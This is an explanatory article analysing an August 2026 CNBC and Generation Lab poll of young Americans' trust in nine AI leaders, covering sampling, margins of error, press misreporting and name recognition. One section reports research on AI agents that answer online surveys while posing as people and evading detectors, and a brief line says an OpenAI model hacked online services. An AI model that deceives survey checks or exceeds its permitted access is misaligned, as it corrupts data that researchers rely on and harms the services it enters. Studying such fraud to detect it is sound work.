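# The August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab survey on young Americans' trust in AI leaders

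## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

In early August 2026, the American business news channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about politics, the economy and artificial intelligence. They asked respondents whether they trusted each of nine AI industry leaders to act responsibly on AI. For every leader, a majority said no, ranging from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. CNBC published the results on August 13.

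Generation Lab is a Washington company that polls only young people. The Generation Lab's *Truths and trends of America's youth*, an older page from its website, lists media, academia, businesses and government as its customers. Chief executive Cyrus Beschloss started the firm because he "didn't understand what young people thought about things", according to The Generation Lab's profile page, *Cyrus Beschloss*. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* reports that CNBC often works with the firm and invites Beschloss on air to explain the findings, adding some sarcasm about how predictable the message has become.

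The CNBC poll is easy to confuse with another Generation Lab poll of the same age group, which the news site Axios published on the same day, August 13. For the Axios poll, Generation Lab questioned 1,075 adults between July 29 and August 4 (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). That poll also covered AI and the economy, but the results on the nine leaders come only from the CNBC poll.

CNBC led its article with democratic socialism, which 46% of respondents viewed favorably and 23% unfavorably. Walker (2026), in *Poll Demonstrates Nearly Half of Young Americans Back Democratic Socialism*, reports that 78% chose "bad", "very bad" or "couldn't be worse" to describe the economy, while 17% chose "pretty good" and 5% chose something better. Half expected the economy to get worse, and 22% expected it to get better.

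### How 1,088 people can stand for millions

A poll questions a sample, a small group meant to represent a much larger one, here the tens of millions of Americans between 18 and 34. Santhanam (2022), in *What polling does — and doesn't — tell us*, compares this to judging a pot of soup by one spoonful. It works only if the sample resembles the larger group. Keeter, in the Pew Research Center's *Polling course overview*, ranks the choice of respondents above everything else that affects a poll's accuracy. The safest choice is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. One way to get such a sample is to draw at random from a list of all residential addresses.

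Even a carefully drawn sample comes out unbalanced, because some people, such as college graduates, answer polls more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more and others less until the sample matches the population on traits such as education, age and race. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents are graduates, but only 40% of the population are. The pollster then counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half. If 20% of the graduates and 40% of the non-graduates trust some executive, the share who trust that executive is 28% before weighting and 32% after. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster knows about. If people who are angry at technology companies are also more willing to take polls, weighting by education will not necessarily remove that bias.

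The margin of error is how far chance alone is likely to move a poll's percentage. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the professional association of American pollsters, uses the example of a governor with 58% approval in a poll whose margin is 3 percentage points. If the pollster had questioned every adult in the state, the figure would probably (19 times in 20) have been between 55% and 61%. A margin of about 3 points is usual for a sample of 1,000, and doubling the sample reduces it by only about one point.

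The margin of error calculation assumes a probability sample, so whether it suits the CNBC poll depends on how Generation Lab recruits its respondents. It also covers only sampling error, the chance difference between the people surveyed and the population. A confusing question, or one about an unfamiliar subject, can shift a result by more than the margin, and AAPOR says nobody can measure the size of such errors.

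### The question and the nine names

Press reports word the trust question slightly differently. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* on the technology site Futurism, quotes it as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and gives "don't trust" as one of the answers. According to Gizmodo and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, respondents saw nine names and answered whether they trusted each leader to act responsibly on AI. The two versions would be consistent if the question was a grid, with the quoted words on top, the names down the side and columns for "trust" and "don't trust".

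That is a guess, because none of the press reports includes the full questionnaire. The exact answer options and the order of the questions are therefore uncertain. Keeter warns that an earlier question sometimes affects the answers to a later one. Someone who has just called the economy "very bad" may judge a list of rich executives more harshly than someone who sees the list first.

The names cover eight companies:

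- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Alphabet and Google, whose AI products include the Gemini models and the AI summaries in Google's search results.
- Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that also sells AI assistants of its own.
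- Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which is spending billions on data centers for AI.
- Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which also develops the Grok chatbot.
- Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, the supplier of most of the hardware that AI runs on.
- Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, a maker of data-analysis and AI software, and has chaired its board since 2003, as Palantir's *Board of Directors* page records.
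- Alex Karp is Palantir's chief executive and another of its co-founders. He signed Palantir's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) in both capacities.

Palantir is probably the least familiar of these companies to the general public, since it has no mass-market product. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) describes its controversial work helping US immigration authorities locate people for deportation, supplying AI targeting systems to the Pentagon, and providing technology to Israel during the war in Gaza.

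### The results

| Leader | Company | Trust share (%) | Distrust share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35 | 65 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31 | 69 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30 | 70 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29 | 71 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | no exact figure; between 26 and 29 | about 70 |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | 26 | about 75; 74 by subtraction |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24 | about 75; 76 by subtraction |
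| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21 | 79 |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19 | 81 |

The trust shares in the table come from TechSpot, and the distrust shares from Wilkins and TechRadar. Huang is the only leader without an exact number in any report. TechSpot places him between Zuckerberg and Pichai without giving a percentage, and TechRadar includes him in a group at about 70% distrust. If his two shares add up to 100%, as the other leaders' seem to, his distrust share is between 71% and 74%, and the lower half of that range fits "about 70%" better.

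For the six leaders with exact figures for both trust and distrust, the two add up to 100%, from Nadella (35% trust, 65% distrust) to Karp (19% trust, 81% distrust). That leaves no separate share for people who had no opinion or did not recognize the name. Either the question offered only "trust" and "don't trust", or the published percentages omit people who gave some other answer. On democratic socialism, favorable and unfavorable answers add up to 69%, so nearly a third of the respondents must have said something else or skipped the question.

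Nadella ranked first, but almost two respondents did not trust him for each one who did. Karp ranked last, 16 percentage points behind him. Between them came Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, in that order, each one point apart, or about 11 people. TechSpot calls Altman the second-most-trusted on the list, which is correct for these 1,088 respondents, but another sample could easily have put Musk or Zuckerberg second. Moving Karp from last to first would take a much larger sampling error.

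### What "don't trust" covers

A respondent who ticked "don't trust" next to Zuckerberg's name was saying only that they did not trust him to behave responsibly with AI. Nothing in the press reports suggests that the poll defined "responsibly", so each respondent had to decide what it meant. One may have thought of layoffs, another of military contracts or fake videos. Two people could even tick the same box for opposite reasons, one because a company releases powerful models too quickly and the other because it holds them back.

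The answers also don't show how strongly people felt. Karp's 81% distrust share counts mild doubters and furious opponents alike. Trust on AI is also different from favorability, which is a person's overall opinion of someone. Someone could admire Huang as a businessman but not trust him on AI, or dislike Musk but trust his judgment on it.

Distrust of a leader does not amount to rejection of the product either, and here the Axios poll helps, since the same firm questioned the same age group at nearly the same time. In that poll 61% had used ChatGPT in the past month, as Talev reports, and 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Set the 61% beside Altman's trust share of 31%. Even if every single person who trusted Altman also used ChatGPT, 30% of young adults would still be using it without trusting him, which is about half of all its users in the age group.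 The true overlap is probably larger. (The sum assumes that both samples describe the same population about equally well.)

### Where the coverage went wrong

The trust results spread quickly through the technology press and then into general news, and some outlets introduced errors, including a few wrong numbers. Gizmodo lists distrust of Altman at about 75%, the same as Amodei and Pichai. But Wilkins reports 69% distrust, TechSpot reports 31% trust, and TechRadar places him in the group at about 70%. Gizmodo most likely put his name in the wrong group, which makes the second-most-trusted leader look like one of the less trusted ones.

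The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) gives the share who distrust Amodei as 75% in the headline and "more than three in four" in the first sentence, which cannot both be exact. A share of 76% would explain the mismatch, because it rounds to "about 75%" and is also slightly more than three in four.

Enterprise DNA's *Young Workers Distrust AI Leaders*, a page from a company that sells AI training to businesses, correctly reports the 76% figure for Amodei but wrongly says Nadella has "net positive trust". His net trust, the share who trust him minus the share who distrust him, is 35 minus 65, or minus 30 points. Every other leader's is lower, down to minus 62 for Karp. The page also opens by saying that 81% of young Americans distrust "AI executives", but that figure is for Karp alone.

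TechSpot, the most useful source for the trust figures, also reports from another part of the poll that only 26% of respondents had *not* traded on a prediction market such as Kalshi in the past 30 days. That would mean about three in four young Americans had bet on one within a month. It seems more likely that TechSpot misread the result.

Other reports misdescribed the respondents. TechRadar presents some of the findings as the views of "Americans", although nobody over 34 took part. Walker's article refers to "young voters" in its subheading, although the poll covered young adults in general, many of whom may not vote. TechRadar also says young people "increasingly" distrust AI and its promoters, but one poll cannot show an increase, and no report mentions an earlier round of the same question. It calls the reasons for the distrust "fairly clear", citing the 45% who expected AI to harm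 their careers. Career fears and distrust may well be linked in the poll's data, but showing this would require comparing the trust answers of people who did and did not fear for their careers, and no press report gives that comparison.

In the Euronews article *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, Lahiri (2026) writes that "only 36%" wanted an independent expert body to set the rules for AI. Quoted without the 40% who preferred the federal government, that figure can wrongly suggest a lack of interest in rules.

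The largest distortions concern what the question meant. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, writes that respondents did not trust the executives to "responsibly expand the use of AI". The reported question doesn't mention expansion, and a person who wants AI to shrink might answer the two versions differently. Futurism went furthest, with a headline saying that young people hate AI executives and a summary describing the nine as "deeply loathed". In the text, Wilkins calls the trust shares "appalling approval ratings". Some respondents no doubt hate some of these men, but the question didn't measure how strongly they felt or whether they approved of the executives' overall performance. Respondents answered a narrower question, apparently with only two options. A 25-year-old who had never heard of Karp, and saw no reason to vouch for a stranger, would also have been counted among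 the 81%.

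## Who answered, and how exact are the percentages?

The respondents to the CNBC poll probably first came across Generation Lab through an online advertisement. Press reports on the poll do not describe how the firm found them, but CNBC and Generation Lab's *Youth & Money in the USA* (October 2023), an earlier survey of 1,039 people in the same age group, describes the firm's general method at the back of its slides.

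No later full description has turned up. The slides for a follow-up poll three months later, CNBC and Generation Lab's *Youth & Money in the USA* (2024), describe the method in two sentences, and the note that Talev printed under the Axios poll in August 2026 covers only the dates, the make-up of the sample and the margin of error. Details of the method may have changed since 2023, as they have before. Around 2020, according to an older Generation Lab page, the firm polled only college students, whom it found through lists from their schools.

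### From an advertisement to a percentage

Generation Lab first draws areas of the country at random, with probability proportional to population, so an area with ten times as many people is ten times as likely to be chosen. If the firm then recruits the same number of people in every chosen area, each resident of the larger area is a tenth as likely to be recruited as a resident of the smaller one. The two effects cancel out, so someone in a big city is as likely to end up in the sample as someone in a small town.

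That only works if people within each area are also chosen at random, and here they aren't. According to Generation Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people join after seeing an ad from one of the firm's recruitment accounts, with "almost no targeting beyond location". The advertising platform's software determines who sees the ad, and those people decide whether to tap it. Someone who ignores all online ads has no chance of joining, and nobody knows what chance the others have.

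Generation Lab describes its panel as a "non-probability panel" in the 2023 slides, although it also claims "the accuracy of a probability-based panel". The firm says it regularly compares its panel with official statistics and high-quality surveys, but the slides include no results from those comparisons.

People who tap on the ad fill in a form about themselves. The form's web address keeps changing, which makes it harder to share the link with friends. The firm verifies their email address and phone number, tracks their location, and uses "digital fingerprinting" (recognizing a device by its technical traits) to stop anyone from signing up twice. For each survey, it divides the panel into groups, picks people at random within them, and invites them by email and text message. Most surveys take one to eight minutes, and respondents usually earn up to $5 for completing one.

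Generation Lab weights the answers, typically by age, gender, race and voting behavior, using Census Bureau figures. The method is called iterative proportional fitting. A computer adjusts the weights until the sample has the right mix of ages, then does the same for gender and race. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones, so the computer repeats the steps until everything matches at once.

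The firm monitors education when recruiting but doesn't mention it among its usual weights. In the Axios poll, 244 of the 1,075 respondents, or 23%, had no more than a high school education. (Talev doesn't say whether those counts are from before or after weighting.) If the true share were 35%, and trust in some leader differed by 10 points between this group and everyone else, the poll would be off by 12% of 10 points, or 1.2 points. That wouldn't matter much for the headline result, but it is more than the gap between some of the leaders.

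### The margin of error

The published margin of error for the CNBC poll is 2.97 percentage points. In a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin for a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Pollsters usually quote the largest margin for the whole poll, which occurs when *p* is one half. For 1,088 people, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,088), or 2.97 points. The margin is smaller for shares further from one half, such as 2.3 points for Karp's trust share of 19%.

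The match is so close that the published figure appears to leave out the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance. Weighting almost always reduces precision, because the estimate depends more heavily on the people with larger weights. A common approximation of the design effect from weighting is *n* times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. In the earlier example of 60 graduates weighted at two-thirds and 40 non-graduates weighted at one and a half, the design effect is 1.17, so those 100 people give about as much precision as 86 unweighted people.

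The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so the CNBC poll's margin would be 3.6 points at a design effect of 1.5 and 4.2 points at 2.0. Generation Lab hasn't published the weights, so the real design effect is unknown, but other pollsters' figures suggest what is normal. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a margin of 3.9 points for 1,122 adults, slightly more people than in CNBC's sample, which implies a design effect of about 1.8. Harvard University's Institute of Politics (IOP) polls people aged 18 to 29. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) reports nearly the same margin as CNBC's, 2.94 points, but with almost twice as many respondents (2,040), which also implies about 1.8. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) implies about 1.6. If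 Generation Lab's weights are as uneven as those behind the 1.8 figures, the CNBC poll's actual margin is about 4 points.

The firm's other polls follow the same pattern. The margins on both sets of CNBC slides fit the simple formula, and the Axios margin is within a few hundredths of a point of it. *Protect Democracy United* (2026), a Generation Lab poll of 2,027 people for the youth political group Voters of Tomorrow, gives a margin of 2.13 points, which is even slightly smaller than the formula's 2.18.

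Whether a poll without random selection should have a margin of error is disputed. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) says the public associates the margin of sampling error with probability-based polls. AAPOR's guidance from 2016 is more permissive and lists the simple formula among four common ways to state the precision of a non-probability sample, so Generation Lab did nothing unusual by using it. But its 2.97-point margin is best read as a minimum, the uncertainty that would remain if recruitment worked as well as a random draw and weighting added no uncertainty.

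None of this changes the main finding. Nadella had the lowest distrust share, at 65%. Even with a design effect of 2.0, the margin of error on that figure is 4 points, so the share would still be at least 61%.

### Which places in the ranking are secure

The margin for a single percentage is the wrong tool for comparing two leaders, because the same 1,088 people rated all nine. A respondent who trusted both Altman and Zuckerberg added one person to each total and left the gap between them unchanged. So did a respondent who trusted neither. Only people who trusted one and not the other affect the gap, and the fewer of them there are, the less room there is for chance. The margin for the gap is

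1.96 × √((*d* − *D*²)/*n*)

where *D* is the gap and *d* is the share of respondents who rated the two leaders differently.

The press reports don't give *d* for any pair, but the trust shares limit it. For example, 35% trusted Nadella and 19% trusted Karp, so at most 54% can have rated them differently, and only if nobody trusted both. At that maximum, the margin of error for the 16-point gap is 4.3 points, or 6.0 with a design effect of 2.0. The gap is larger than either margin, so young adults did trust Nadella more than Karp, unless something other than sampling error produced the difference.

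Altman's 2-point lead over Zuckerberg is much weaker. It exceeds the margin of error only if fewer than about 11% of respondents rated the two men differently, which would require nearly four in five of those who trusted Altman to trust Zuckerberg too. That much overlap seems unlikely given how different their companies' histories are. Even if only 20% rated them differently, the margin would be 2.7 points, which is larger than the lead. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since the unrounded gap between 31% and 29% could be anything from 1 to 3 points.

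The table shows the same test for other pairs of leaders. The last column gives the share of people who would have rated the two leaders differently if opinions of one were unrelated to opinions of the other. The real share is probably lower, because someone who distrusts technology executives in general will give them all the same rating.

| Pair | Gap in trust share (points) | Gap exceeds the margin if fewer than this share rated the two differently | The same, with a design effect of 1.8 | Share if the two opinions were unrelated |
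|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella and Karp | 16 | any share | any share | 41% |
| Nadella and Altman | 4 | 45% | 25% | 44% |
| Amodei and Thiel | 3 | 26% | 14% | 35% |
| Altman and Zuckerberg | 2 | 11% | 6% | 42% |
| Musk and Zuckerberg | 1 | 3% | 2% | 42% |

Nadella's first place looks fairly safe, though a large design effect could put it in doubt. Last place is less certain, because Karp and Thiel are also only 2 points apart. Both lead Palantir, so many people may have given them the same answer, which could make even a 2-point gap real. Checking this would require the individual answers. Nine names also make 36 pairs, so even if young adults trusted all nine equally, chance alone would push one or two pairs past the margin on average.

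### Who joins an online panel

A larger sample would shrink all of these margins, but the respondents would still be the kind of people who tap on ads for paid surveys. The alternative, a random sample, is slow and expensive to collect because young adults rarely answer calls from unknown numbers or letters from pollsters. Even pollsters that do it well run short of young people. For one survey, Pew Research Center (2026), which recruits its panel from random home addresses, invited every eligible member aged 18 to 29 but only a sample of most other groups, which makes sense only if young members are scarce.

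In the 2023 slides, Generation Lab argues for its approach by saying that all young people use the internet, 96% own a smartphone and 90% use at least one social media site. A short text-message survey suits them and is cheap enough to repeat every few months.

*Younger Americans Share Similar Issue Attitudes By Survey Mode* (Bennett, 2024) found that young voters recruited in different ways agreed closely on policy. In June and July 2024, the polling firm Global Strategy Group questioned 4,000 registered voters under 35 for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. It reached 800 of them in each of five ways: by phone, by text message, through an online panel checked against voter records, through an unchecked online panel, and through social media. Averaged over eight issues, progressive positions led by between 28 and 33 points in every group.

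The respondents differed much more than those answers did. Social media recruits, the group closest to Generation Lab's panel, were the most liberal, with 53% calling themselves liberal compared with 37% of phone respondents. They were also more politically active. But they were far less negative about the economy, giving it a net rating of -8 points, compared with -59 among phone respondents and -65 among text respondents.

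The ratings of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the full results, Navigator Research's *Young Americans* (2024), may be the most useful figures for a question about named executives. Social media recruits were milder about both men than phone respondents were. Biden's unfavorable ratings exceeded his favorable ones by 7 points among social media recruits and by 37 among phone respondents; for Trump the figures were 4 and 24. If Generation Lab's panelists resemble the social media recruits, they may be more generous than average toward famous people, and the poll may understate distrust. But a liberal and politically active group may be harsher toward billionaires in particular, and the study doesn't show which bias is stronger.

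The comparison also has limits, because Navigator interviewed only registered voters, while Generation Lab includes people who never vote. The CNBC respondents also seem less cheerful than Navigator's recruits, since 78% of them described the economy as bad or worse, though two years of economic news came between the surveys.

### Respondents who don't mean what they tick

Any survey that pays attracts some people who want only the money and click through as fast as they can without trying to answer truthfully. Researchers call them bogus respondents. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) looked for them in a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 American adults. Opt-in polls are polls that people can sign up for themselves.

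Mercer asked about things that almost nobody has done. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had invented. In all, 18% gave at least one impossible answer, and the share was especially high among those who said they were 18 to 29. This is probably because bogus respondents of all ages pretend to be young to get into more surveys, since researchers want young people. Mercer doesn't conclude that young people are careless. In an earlier Pew study, errors for young adults were on average nearly twice as large as for the whole population.

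Bogus respondents also tend to pick the first answer listed. When Pew reversed the order of the answers, the share choosing a given answer changed by an average of 11 points among 18- to 29-year-olds, compared with 3 points among people over 64. The order of the answers in the CNBC question is unknown.

A false trend among young people can spread widely before anyone catches it. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, reported that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12%, with growth among young people. It later withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 poll behind it, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. By contrast, NatCen found in the British Social Attitudes survey that 26% of Christians under 35 attended monthly, down from an average of 36% before the pandemic.

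Generation Lab's panel differs from Pew's test sample in ways that probably make cheating harder. Pew deliberately used respondents from a large online marketplace, where the same person can take many surveys for different clients. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, the pollster Courtney Kennedy imagines someone earning $30,000 a month by using five AI accounts that each take 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece. On Generation Lab's panel, each extra account would need its own phone number, and the firm decides when to send a survey.

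However, checking who people are doesn't guarantee that they answer carefully. Mercer also tested this, by asking respondents for their name and address and keeping only those who matched a voter file. The data got slightly worse, because many honest people had refused to give their details and a fair number of bogus respondents had given details that matched, though perhaps not their own. One sign of a bogus respondent is answering yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which 12% of those who agreed to give their details did, compared with only 3% of those who refused.

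Even if 18% of the CNBC respondents were bogus, as in Pew's sample, a majority of the genuine respondents would still distrust Nadella. If the bogus respondents ticked boxes at random, the distrust share among genuine respondents would be 68% instead of 65%. If they all ticked "trust", it would be 79%, and if they all ticked "don't trust", it would be 57%. They are more likely to have ticked "trust", since according to Kennedy bogus respondents tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". For genuine respondents to be evenly split over Nadella, 30% of the sample would have to be bogus and all of them would have to tick "don't trust". For Karp, 62% would have to be bogus and do the same.

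### Answers from AI

The newest worry is that the respondent may be an AI program. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described an AI agent he had built to take surveys by itself. It gave coherent, plausible answers and passed the usual quality checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a sensible answer came from a human.

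Five survey methodologists answered him in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), a letter they published themselves after the journal *PNAS* rejected it. They accept that an AI agent can fill in a survey when somebody gives it the link, but argue that staying undetected in a managed panel is much harder, because the agent needs a verified identity and a believable history there. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that sells access to such a panel, and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. Their distinction is still useful here. Large numbers of invented young people would have trouble passing Generation Lab's phone checks, but a real panelist who pastes a survey link into an AI agent would pass them all.

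Evidence from the field was mostly reassuring as of spring 2026. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* describes a search for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) answers "not yet" and reports that Prolific's detector correctly sorted all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. (The lead author is the same Prolific employee.) *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes researchers who worry more about careless people than about bots.

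That evidence is quickly going out of date, and detection gets harder when the agent has better instructions. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing tools easily spot text from people who simply ask a chatbot for answers. The same tools did little better than guessing against agents told to imitate a particular person throughout a survey. Adding clues from the agents' behavior improved detection, but a determined cheat can get around individual clues.

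People who use AI for help are far more common than autonomous agents, but they matter less for this question because ticking "trust" or "don't trust" takes less effort than asking a chatbot. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific participants said they had used a language model in some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The problem was first noticed in answers to open-ended questions, where a chatbot saves people the trouble of writing.

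If AI agents did answer for some of the 1,088 respondents, they might push the results in the opposite direction from ordinary bogus respondents. Kennedy notes that AI systems asked to stand in for the public tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement within them. An agent told to answer as a typical 24-year-old might well select "don't trust" all nine times, based on a stereotype that young people distrust technology billionaires.

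## Does "don't trust" mean distrust when the name is unfamiliar?

About half of American adults do not know who Dario Amodei is. In the CNBC poll, 24% of young adults trusted him to act responsibly on AI and about 76% did not. Those two figures cover all respondents, so the 76% presumably includes some who did not know who he was. The number of such respondents, and what they meant by their answer, affects how to read every figure in the poll except perhaps Musk's.

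### Why the shares add up to 100

The exact trust and distrust shares always add up to 100%, such as 31 and 69 for Altman. Rounding could hide respondents with no opinion, but no more than 1% of the total. If respondents could have answered "I don't know this person", far more than 1% would surely have done so for the head of Palantir. So either the poll didn't offer that answer or CNBC left it out of the results, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

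Two question formats could have produced these numbers. Respondents may have had to choose "trust" or "don't trust" for each name, or they may have ticked the people they trust on a list, with the pollster counting every unticked name as "don't trust". The question as Futurism quotes it begins "who do you trust", which would suit a list, but the "don't trust" answer suits a forced choice better.

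In a forced choice, someone who has never heard of Karp has to decide to tick "don't trust", whereas on a list they can skip his name. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) found in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* that people select more items when they have to answer yes or no to each one than when they tick items on a list. If CNBC used a list, a forced choice would probably have produced somewhat higher trust shares. The nine trust shares add up to about 242%, so the average respondent trusted 2.4 of the nine leaders, but that is plausible with either format and doesn't show which one CNBC used.

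CNBC could also have offered a third answer and then recalculated the percentages without the people who chose it. Amodei's 76% would then describe only people with an opinion of him, perhaps half the sample. But Generation Lab's other results make this less likely. In the Axios poll, Talev reports that 36% trusted neither party more to bring down the cost of living, while 26% chose the Democrats and 22% the Republicans. Those answers add up to 84%, so nobody had rescaled them to 100%. The CNBC results on democratic socialism also add up to well under 100%.

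### How well people know the leaders

In April 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 American adults how favorably they viewed several technology executives, and it did let them answer "not familiar with this person". It published the results separately for each executive, under titles including *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026). Nearly everybody knows Elon Musk, and the results for him were titled *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026).

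| Leader | Not familiar (%) | Neither favorable nor unfavorable (%) | Favorable (%) | Unfavorable (%) | Distrust share in the CNBC poll (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 50 | 24 | 12 | 13 | 76 |
| Jensen Huang | 45 | 25 | 18 | 12 | 71 to 74 |
| Sam Altman | 31 | 24 | 18 | 28 | 69 |
| Elon Musk | 2 | 16 | 34 | 47 | 70 |

The four distrust shares are within 7 points of one another, but the unfavorable shares range from 12% to 47%. The unfavorable share is about a sixth of the distrust share for Amodei and Huang, two-fifths for Altman and two-thirds for Musk. Huang is the oddest case, because more adults viewed him favorably than unfavorably in April, but more than 70% of young adults didn't trust him on AI in August.

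The two polls differ in other ways, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole gap. Verasight questioned adults of all ages, and young adults may be more critical. It also asked about favorability rather than trust on AI. The polls were four months apart, and TechSpot notes that by August an OpenAI model had hacked several online services.

Musk's figures give a rough idea of how much the differences in age, question and date matter. His distrust share is 23 points higher than his unfavorable share, and almost none of that gap can come from people who don't know him, because only 2% of adults were unfamiliar with him. The same gap is 41 points for Altman and 63 for Amodei. If those differences added about 23 points for everyone, they would leave 18 points unexplained for Altman and 40 for Amodei, somewhat less than the shares of adults who don't know them (31% and 50%). But the 23 points may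 not apply to Altman and Amodei, because most people made up their minds about Musk long ago.

The comparison also depends on which poll is used. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, has commissioned two polls of registered voters that covered Altman. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Survey Results* (2025), a June 2025 poll of 541 voters by Public Policy Polling, 50% viewed him unfavorably and 36% were not sure. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted among 1,800 voters in December 2025, 30% viewed him unfavorably and 44% had no opinion. With the Public Policy Polling figure, unfavorable views would equal nearly three-quarters of Altman's distrust share, instead of two-fifths. But that poll's respondents were harsher in general, with 74% viewing Zuckerberg unfavorably, compared with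 49% in the Morning Consult poll. In all three polls, about a third or more of respondents had no view of Altman.

The evidence is thinner for the other leaders. In the Public Policy Polling survey, 28% were not sure about Pichai. YouGov's *Peter Thiel* page reports that 45% of American adults had heard of him and 13% disliked him. The 45% figure dates from about May 2025, and more people may know him now. No comparable figures turned up for Nadella or Karp, who came first and last in the CNBC poll.

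### Do young adults know the names better?

No poll seems to break down recognition of these executives by age, but some do so for their companies and products. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey that the California Institute of Technology ran with YouGov, in which 2,187 registered voters were asked which companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each Big Tech company listed (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta). The figures were 74% for OpenAI, 54% for Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for Musk's xAI.

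Voters aged 18 to 30 knew the AI companies better than those aged 65 and over did, by 13 points for OpenAI and 29 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 59% of people aged 18 to 29 had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model, compared with about half of each older group. Young adults may well be more familiar with Amodei than adults in general are, but he is probably not a household name among them, since 41% had not heard of his company's main product.

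The company figures also suggest that Verasight's April poll, if anything, overstates how many people know the executives. Fewer people should know a company's boss than the company itself, but the two shares were similar. In Verasight's poll, 50% of adults gave an answer other than "not familiar" for Amodei, 55% for Huang and 69% for Altman, while 47%, 54% and 74% of voters had heard of their respective companies. Verasight printed the company's name in brackets after each executive's, so some people may have recognized "Anthropic" and answered on that basis. Someone who has heard of Anthropic but knows nothing about Amodei could easily choose "neither favorable nor unfavorable".

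In the Caltech survey, the age gap ran the other way for the five Big Tech companies, with young voters 8 to 14 points less likely than the oldest to say they had heard of them. It is hard to believe that around one in ten young American voters has never heard of Google, so some of them probably hurried through the list and left boxes unticked. The opposite mistake was rare, since only 1.8% of all voters claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up. If CNBC used a list, names that respondents skipped in haste would have counted as distrusted.

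### What happens when people can say they have no opinion

Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly by asking half of a sample a question with a no-opinion option and the other half the same question without it. The best-known results concern topics people can't know much about. Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer gave one when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

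Schuman and Presser reported similar experiments with real but obscure legislation in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 30% of people gave an opinion on a little-known farm trade bill when the interviewer didn't mention that they could have no opinion, and about 10% did when the interviewer mentioned it. Schuman and Presser concluded that the people who answered had mostly guessed from the bill's name what it might be about and applied their general attitudes to that guess, rather than choosing at random. Somebody who reads "Dario Amodei, CEO of Anthropic" in a question about AI and doesn't recognize the name can likewise answer from their attitudes toward CEOs and AI.

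In those studies, people could tell the interviewer that they didn't know, and most did. The CNBC poll was online and offered only two answers. If respondents couldn't skip the question, everyone who didn't know Amodei had to choose one, so the effect could be considerably larger than in the classic experiments.

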